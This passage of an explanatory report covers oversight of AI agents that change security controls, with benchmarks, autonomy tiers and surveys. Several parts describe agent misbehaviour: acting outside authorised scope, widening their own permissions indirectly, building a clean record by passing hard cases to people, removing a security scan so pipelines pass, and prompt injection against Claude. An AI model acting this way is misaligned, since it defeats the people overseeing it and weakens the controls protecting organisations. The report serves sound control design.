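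When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict accepted it, and 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided. The latter difference was not statistically significant.

The analysts knew that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, so it was reasonable to trust them. Correct verdicts also helped, as 86% of the analysts who saw them recognised harmless emails as harmless, compared with 65% of the control group. The order of the emails may explain part of the gap on the reversed verdicts, because the group with verdicts received the emails marked malicious first.

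Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent calls harmless, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. That makes sense for a queue of mostly harmless emails. But the control group caught most of the attacks, so independent human judgement was useful until the agent's reassurance replaced it. An approver of security changes could therefore study the proposed rule and its computed effects, record a view, and only then read the agent's explanation of why the rule is safe.

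### Access policies written by models

The agents' error rate depends heavily on the task. In three tests published in 2026, a model turned a written requirement into an access policy, much as the manufacturer's agent turns a supplier's request into a rule. Teams that shared some members at Stevens Institute of Technology ran the first two tests.

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested how well models write policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. Each model had one attempt at each of 375 requirements, with no feedback, and a solver checked the resulting policies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a fully correct policy for 33.6% of the requirements and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for 30.7%, although 97.9% and 100% of their policies, respectively, were valid Cedar. A check for valid Cedar alone would have accepted nearly all of the incorrect policies.

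One of their examples shows how a wrong policy can look right. Under the requirement, nobody except a finance manager may issue a payment, and never outside business hours. The invoice must also be approved, but managers on the corporate network are exempt from that condition. It is tempting to write this as two rules:

1. Allow finance managers to issue payments during business hours if the invoice is approved.
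2. Allow finance managers to issue payments from the corporate network.

The second rule was supposed to waive only the need for an approved invoice, but it doesn't mention business hours, so a manager at the office can issue payments at midnight. Each rule seems to match part of the requirement, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could easily approve both. A correct version adds a third rule that forbids all payments outside business hours.

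The models granted too much access more often than too little, and users seldom report having too much. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of the checks for missing access. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

The headline figures are strict because a policy counted as correct only if it passed every check, and the average requirement in the full dataset had between seven and eight checks. Both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. A system that uses another model, GPT-5.5, produced the checks, and people reviewed only a sample, so some recorded errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous requirement.

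*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate in a related test, which used 200 requirements for which a conventional program had produced the correct policy. GPT-6-Luna matched the correct policy exactly in 66% of cases when it wrote the policy directly, and in 89% with the AutoCedar system. The system first breaks the requirement into small statements for a person or another model to approve. A solver then checks the policy against those statements and returns each failure, with an example, to the model writing the policy.

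AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, but 19 of the finished policies, about one in ten, were wrong. These errors show the danger of a wrong reference policy. The 19 policies passed every check the solver made, but the approved statements did not capture the requirement exactly, which the solver can't detect.

Specific feedback helped models correct their mistakes. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, that initially got 42.9% of the policies right. This rose to 64.0% when they told it which checks had failed and gave examples, but only to 45.3% when they told it just that the policy was wrong. A policy check that returns the offending connection therefore helps the agent improve its next attempt more than a bare refusal does.

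The third test had a different main error. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), both of Apple, gave a Claude model 372 short statements from an older research collection. With a single prompt, Claude produced a correct policy for only 15.3% of them, mostly because it returned no policy for 295. A system that extracted the parts of each statement, checked them and tested the result got 50.3% right. The gap was smaller for the 77 statements where both methods produced a policy, with the single prompt getting 74.0% right and the system 90.9%.

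A missing policy is a fairly safe failure because somebody will notice it. Errors in the policies that were produced were harder to see. Single-prompt policies included a working prohibition in only three of the eight cases that called for one. In three of five cases, they omitted the condition that people may see only their own records, and in four of nine they omitted a condition about a record's status. These samples are too small to give reliable rates. The researchers also counted a policy as correct if it passed automated tests, which is a weaker standard than a solver's proof.

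None of the three tests had people write the same policies, so the results don't show whether models do worse than engineers. Engineers' own policies are a poor standard. *Reparo* doesn't treat the policies in developers' code as correct, because errors in them are common. It cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers trying to share one dataset exposed 38 terabytes through an overly permissive link. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* observes that people struggle to verify even simple policies written by hand. A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same requests, hide who wrote each policy, and use a solver to grade them all.

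### Hardening servers and editing delivery pipelines

An agent changing a live system can try something, see what happens and try again, unlike one that gets a single attempt at a policy. In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues at the defence company L3Harris and Texas A&M University tested this in June 2026 on server hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to close off routes of attack. They used a US military checklist of secure settings and three virtual Linux machines that violated it in different numbers of places.

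One agent proposed a fix for each violation, and two others reviewed the proposal. The first agent then applied the fix, and a scanner rechecked the setting. The agent had up to three attempts at each violation, and the system went through the list three times. The table shows the share of violations that each model had fixed by the end.

| Model | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
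|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.8% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Mercury 2 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 72.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8% | 38.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.7% | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.8% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Trinity Large | 36.4% | 36.1% | 24.7% |

The largest model, Trinity Large, came last on the large machine. Hamara and colleagues suspect that skill at using tools to gather information matters more than size. They also suggest that the large machine had more of the easy violations, such as wrong file permissions, which would explain why the best models did better there. Each model had only 11 to 18 violations to fix on the small machine, so one extra fix changes its percentage by several points. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026.

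The published rates also leave out some violations. The large machine started with about 250, but the rates are based on 150. The 110 fixes by gpt-oss-120b would be 44% of all 250.

SHIELDS measured one kind of error, a violation that remains after the agent has finished. This error is mild because the server is no less secure than before. The fix rate doesn't show whether a successful fix broke an application or weakened another setting, because the scanner checked only the setting being fixed. A team using such a system on the ordering server would have to test separately that suppliers could still place orders.

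The review in SHIELDS was also weaker than it sounds. The first agent had instructions to wait for approval, but to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections, so a rejected change could still reach the server. The reviewer had instructions to approve any plan that would work, unless it was actively harmful or created new risks. The same model played every role in each run, so the reviewer was likely to share the first agent's misunderstandings.

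*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied edits proposed on GitHub by five coding agents: Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Automated runs succeeded 75.6% of the time after edits that changed the configuration of a project's delivery pipeline and 74.9% of the time after other edits, a difference that chance could explain. Project maintainers accepted 67.8% of the edits that changed the configuration and 71.8% of the rest.

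Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. This compares agents only with themselves, and about a quarter of the runs in each group did not succeed. Success rates varied far more between agents than between the two kinds of edit. For configuration edits, they ranged from 64% for Codex to about 83% for Devin and Cursor.

A successful run is a poor measure of security. If an agent deletes the step that scans the software for known flaws, the pipeline has one fewer way to fail, so the run is more likely to succeed. Ghaleb didn't sort the failures by cause. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) summarises other tests, in which models wrote pipeline configurations from a description. The typical errors were missing steps and misread requirements, and some files had the correct syntax but broke the rules of the service meant to run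 them. A service will normally reject a file that breaks its rules, but it won't detect a missing security scan.

### How volume multiplies missed errors

An agent that makes fewer errors than an engineer can still leave more of them in the system, because it makes more changes and its reviewers get tired. The number of errors that nobody catches is

missed errors = changes × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

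The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works. They don't come from any of the studies.

| Invented case | Changes | Error rate | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the changes and colleagues review them | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| An agent writes ten times as many for the same reviewers | 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 120 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 60 |
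| A policy check catches 90% of errors, and people catch 5% of the rest | 10,000 | 2% | 90.5% | 19 |

In the second case, the agent is as accurate as the engineers and the number of changes rises tenfold, but missed errors rise thirtyfold, from four to 120, because the reviewers catch half as large a share of errors. Even if the agent made half as many errors, the reviewers would miss 60. To get back to four missed errors with tired reviewers, the agent would have to make no more than one error in 1,500 changes. If it kept its 2% error rate, the reviewers would have to catch 98% of the errors.

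The last case deliberately uses a low catch rate for people, 5%, because the mistakes that get past a good check are likely to be subtle. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers did worse on the commands that auto mode had missed than on the full set. A person who normally catches 40% of errors may therefore catch a smaller share of what the policy check misses, which would leave more than 12 errors. However, people who see only a few difficult cases may be less tired, so the true rate could be higher than 5%.

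If the additional 9,000 changes close old openings that nobody had time to deal with, the company may be safer with 120 errors than it was with four. The formula gives every missed error the same weight, although a rule that wrongly blocks a supplier for an afternoon does far less harm than one that exposes payroll data. A company should therefore do the calculation separately for changes that loosen controls and changes that tighten them.

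An AI agent's error rate can also rise when somebody is trying to cause errors. On a benchmark that Anthropic cites, attackers hid instructions in material that Claude Opus 4.7 read. They succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when they could adapt and try 100 times. An attacker can make many attempts against an agent that reads hundreds of suppliers' emails a day.

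The best figure for the detection rate is one the company measures itself. It can put deliberately wrong proposals into the queue, make sure they can't take effect, and count how many the reviewers refuse. The test needs a fair number of these proposals, because a small sample gives an imprecise rate. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. In the first case in the table, that range corresponds to between about one and about nine missed errors.

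## Choosing oversight for each kind of change

An organisation can use a different one of the four positions for each kind of change. The manufacturer could let software block a hostile address immediately, leave routine supplier rules to a policy check, have an engineer approve anything that opens a server to the internet, and bar agents from the audit log. It then needs a consistent way to sort changes and a written record that staff can turn into permissions.

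### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

In August 2026 the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for such a record. It is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, such as isolating infected laptops or clearing out old firewall rules. Each row holds five decisions:

1. Autonomy: how independently the agent may take each kind of action.
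2. Accountable person: who answers for the agent's actions. The duty belongs to a role, so it passes to the next person in the job.
3. Gate: where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action.
4. Residual risk: the harm that could still happen, and the safeguard that limits it.
5. Re-evaluation: the events that reopen the decision, and the date on which the row expires.

Zeltser adapted the five autonomy levels from those used for self-driving cars. They correspond fairly well to the four positions.

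| Level | What happens | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work without AI | Forbid |
| L1, Advisory | The agent recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action | Forbid |
| L2, Supervised | The agent performs each action after a person approves it | Human approval |
| L3, Conditional | The agent acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | Pre-approval |
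| L4, Independent | The agent acts, and a person audits afterwards | Act first |

The last match is loose, because most people who would let software act first also want limits on what it may do.

An agent can have a different level for each of five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An action is a write if the agent can restore the earlier state in the same system without a saved copy. Otherwise it is a delete. Turning off a firewall rule is therefore a write, and removing the rule is a delete. In one of Zeltser's sample rows, whose values are invented, an agent turns off firewall rules unused for 90 days, and an engineer approves each permanent removal.

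This scheme needs some adjustment for security controls because it doesn't separate loosening from tightening. Turning off a rule that has matched no traffic for 90 days is safe for security if the rule allows a former supplier in, but if it blocks an attacker who has been quiet for that long, turning it off could let the attacker back in. The manufacturer could fix this by limiting the row to rules that allow traffic. The scheme also counts granting a permission as a write because the agent can revoke it, but Zeltser points out that revoking it doesn't undo what the person did while holding it.

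When a row expires, every action above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row based on the agent's recent record. This is deliberately inconvenient, to push that person to decide. But the drop could be dangerous for an agent that responds to attacks. If its row expired on a Friday night, the response to an intrusion on Saturday would have to wait for an analyst. Such rows should expire during working hours, with a warning some weeks before.

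### Autonomy tiers for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. The scheme sorts actions by type and by where they take place, such as in staging, a copy of the live system used for final tests.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
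| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

Despite the denial in the last row, an agent can propose deleting a live application by editing the configuration files, and the deletion goes ahead if a person merges the edit. Zeltser would let an agent delete with a person's approval, and in the firewall example would consider letting it delete within limits after two quarters without a mistake.

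The two schemes differ partly because they make different assumptions. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker has taken full control of the agent, so the worst action it could take matters much more than its track record. Zeltser treats the agent more like a junior doctor who earns independence under supervision. But if the agent reads emails, web pages or other material an attacker could have written, Zeltser says that any action where a mistake would do serious harm should stay at L2 or below, or have tighter limits.

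The Kubernetes proposal also includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals by the policy check, or a change that doesn't improve the original alert. A faulty agent could trip the breaker without any attacker, and Podala Narasimha considers runaway repair loops the most likely harm in practice.

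Both schemes are proposals supported by reasoning, without measured outcomes. Zeltser gives no results from organisations that have used the matrix. Podala Narasimha reports no attack rates or costs and leaves the experiments to future work, including a count of how many approvals staff would need to give at each tier.

### Six questions about a change

The following questions draw on both schemes and on the evidence about how security changes go wrong.

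1. Does the change loosen a control? If so, users are unlikely to report a mistake.
2. How many people or systems does it affect? The count should include everyone the control covers as well as whoever asked for the change.
3. How quickly can staff undo it? Restoring the setting may not reverse the harm.
4. Can a program check it? A no-new-access check can establish what a rule permits, though it can't tell whether anybody needs the access.
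5. Does it weaken records or limits on the agent itself? If it does, people may lose the means to notice or stop the agent's next mistake.
6. What does delay cost? An hour's wait may give an intruder the payroll server, or may only annoy a salesperson.

The first question is whether a change weakens records or the agent's own limits. If it does, the agent shouldn't have permission to make it, and the other questions hardly matter. Any other change that loosens a control needs a decision before it takes effect. A policy check can make that decision if it covers everything a human approver would want to know; otherwise, a person should make it.

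Acting before a person approves makes the most sense for changes that tighten security, provided the change affects few people, staff can reverse it quickly, and waiting would do serious harm. A tightening change that could stop the whole factory needs a person's approval first, unless the attack would clearly do more damage than the shutdown.

### Six changes at the manufacturer

The table applies these questions to six changes. The answers are for a typical case, and a detail such as who uses an address can change them.

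| Change | Loosens? | Who or what it affects | Can staff undo it? | Can a program check it? | Weakens records or the agent's limits? | Cost of an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one address for an hour | No | Everyone behind the address | Yes, and it ends by itself | Yes | No | Possibly high |
| Disable an employee's account | No | One person | Yes, in minutes | Partly | No | High if an intruder is using it |
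| Open a port to the internet | Yes | Anyone online can reach the server | The port, but not a data theft | Partly | No | Usually low |
| Grant an administrator role | Yes | Everything the role controls | The role, but not its use | Partly | Possibly | Usually low |
| Turn off an audit log | Yes | Everyone whose actions it records | The setting, but not the lost events | Yes | Yes | Usually low |
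| Edit the agent's own permissions | Usually | Everything the agent can reach | The permission, but not its use | Partly | Yes | Low |

**Blocking one address for an hour.** The agent may do this immediately, and a person reviews it on the next working day. The block affects little and expires on its own, while a delay could let an attack continue. Attackers can write to the logs the agent reads, so it needs tight limits. It may block only one address at a time, for only an hour, and never an address on a protected list of suppliers and offices. If many people share the address, an analyst should decide whether to block it, since a mobile network can put thousands of customers behind one address.

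**Disabling an employee's account.** The agent may disable an ordinary account before a person reviews the decision if a separate detection system reports with high confidence that an intruder is using it. If the report is wrong, one employee loses a little working time, whereas an intruder could read confidential mail for as long as the account stays open. Zeltser's sample row for isolating laptops suggests a sensible limit of five accounts per incident, with the person in charge of the response deciding whether to disable more. Re-enabling an account loosens a control, so the help desk should do it after confirming who is asking.

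This choice could change if other people or systems depend on the account. If the account runs the nightly payroll transfer, or belongs to one of the few administrators who could repair the system, a person should approve the action first. When someone leaves the company, there is no attack to respond to, so a policy check against the personnel records is enough.

**Opening a port to the internet.** An engineer approves the exact rule after a program computes which new connections it would allow. A mistake could expose the server to anyone, while a delay usually does little harm. The policy check can confirm that the rule opens only one port on one server, but it can't determine whether the software on that server is fit for public use. If the server sits in a separate network that holds only public material, and the security team has already listed it as safe to expose, the manufacturer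 could pre-approve the rule.

**Granting an administrator role.** The agent may draft the request, but an independent person approves it and separate software assigns the role. The agent's account should never be able to assign roles, because the agent could use that power to expand its own access. For the same reason, Podala Narasimha gives agents no permissions over the objects that define access rights.

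A policy check could replace the approver if the role were narrow and short-lived. For example, the engineer on the night rota might receive administrator rights on one group of servers for four hours. Being on duty would be the reason for the access, and a program could confirm it from the rota. The agent would still only submit the request.

**Turning off an audit log.** The agent may not do this. A person makes the change under their own account, with approval from someone outside the team whose actions the log records. Switching the log back on can't recover the events it missed, and the usual benefit of switching it off is lower storage costs, which aren't urgent. If a test confirmed that a second log already held the same events, the manufacturer could let the agent propose the change for ordinary human approval. If a log is doing harm, for instance by storing customers' passwords in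 readable form, a person might stop it at once, start a corrected one and have the decision reviewed afterwards.

**Editing the agent's own permissions.** The agent may not do this either, however small the edit, because every other limit here depends on its permissions staying as people set them. The ban also has to cover indirect routes. In Kubernetes, an agent with write access to its own area might widen its cloud permissions by editing a label on its account, so Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to own the link between the account and those permissions. The one reasonable exception is an edit that only removes permissions, if a program outside the agent confirms this. A person would have to approve restoring them.

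### Widening and withdrawing authority

These choices shouldn't be permanent. An agent that has handled hundreds of requests well may warrant more freedom, and one with a new model may warrant less. Greater capability doesn't automatically justify more authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) notes that a simple controller can run one pre-approved recovery action without being able to diagnose faults in general, while an agent highly skilled at investigating may have no permission to change anything.

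An agent should gain authority over one kind of action at a time, because a good record of blocking addresses is no evidence that it opens ports well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping separate records for each kind of action, covering what the agent proposed, what reviewers changed and whether anyone later reversed it. The approval rate can be misleading. If an engineer corrects the address in each of 50 draft rules and then approves them all, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would have made 50 mistakes on its own. Approvals without corrections are better evidence, unless reversals are also rising, which may mean that reviewers have stopped checking the proposals.

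The record also has to be long enough. In one of Zeltser's sample rows, three months of accurate laptop isolations is enough to let the agent isolate up to five laptops by itself. If there were 30 isolations in those three months and no errors, the true error rate could still be almost one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. That uncertainty may be acceptable for laptops that the help desk can release in minutes, but it is far too great for opening ports.

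A lack of complaints is especially weak evidence about loosening changes. Under the sample row for firewall rules, the agent loses authority after the first outage that staff trace to it. This would catch an agent that turns off rules people need, but turning off a blocking rule causes no outage, so an agent that does this could keep a perfect record. Before giving an agent more freedom to loosen controls, the manufacturer should have someone inspect a sample of its past changes and compute what each one made reachable.

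Another difficulty is that an agent may produce the evidence used to judge its competence. It could build up a clean record by handling easy requests and passing the hard ones to people. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) therefore sets a fixed ceiling on the authority an agent can earn. The agent's record determines how much authority it has below that ceiling, and the ceiling limits the damage if the record is wrong. For the manufacturer, this would mean that an agent could never earn the right to edit its own permissions, however well it performed.

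It makes sense for an agent's authority to be harder to gain than to lose. Under *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains authority only with evidence of competence in a particular skill and a person's recorded authorisation. If quality falls, the system withdraws that authority automatically. The agent should then still be able to draft changes for a person to approve, so that a temporary drop in quality doesn't stop the work entirely.

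Switching to a new model should also reopen the decision, because the authority was based on the old model's record. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a changed agent should stay inactive or restricted if the system can't establish its new authority, rather than inherit the previous version's. The manufacturer could test the new model on stored old requests, including some it should refuse, and compare its proposals with the correct responses. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, similarly replays past tests and lowers an agent's level if the results get worse. Like the two schemes above, these are designs whose value for security changes is unproven.

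Lowering a level in a table has no effect until somebody changes the agent's actual permissions. Zeltser suggests measuring how long that takes and regularly comparing a sample of rows with the current settings.

### What organisations allow today

Illumio, which sells network segmentation software, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% said they could see how AI uses their data and systems.

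If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 21% of the organisations had handed over such decisions without being able to audit everything their agents did. The 70% figure covers decisions of every kind, so it doesn't mean that most organisations let agents change firewalls alone. Lagonsin (2026), *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports more specifically that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, though that doesn't mean they did so. Only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, and Illumio has a commercial interest in persuading the rest to do the same.

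Security teams seem more cautious about using AI in their own operations. In a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, which sells AI-based threat detection, 14% let AI take some remedial actions independently, 70% required human approval, and 13% limited it to recommendations. These answers are compatible with Illumio's, because a company can let an agent approve refunds while still requiring an analyst to approve every account block.

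Some companies may be becoming more careful about letting AI agents change live systems without human review. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some changes without review or were building towards it, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. Different people chose to answer each month, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested agents before release reported at least one agent that passed those tests and then caused a failure for customers.

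Organisations may also be too confident in the limits they set on agents. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence, which sells security products for AI agents. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Cequence reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the access their tasks required. According to TechInformed, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation.

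For that reason, a record of agents' authority should start with what the agents can do now. Zeltser advises starting with two or three workflows and writing down how they run today, even if nobody intended them to run that way. At the manufacturer, the network team would first list every account that can edit the firewall and find out which ones an agent uses.
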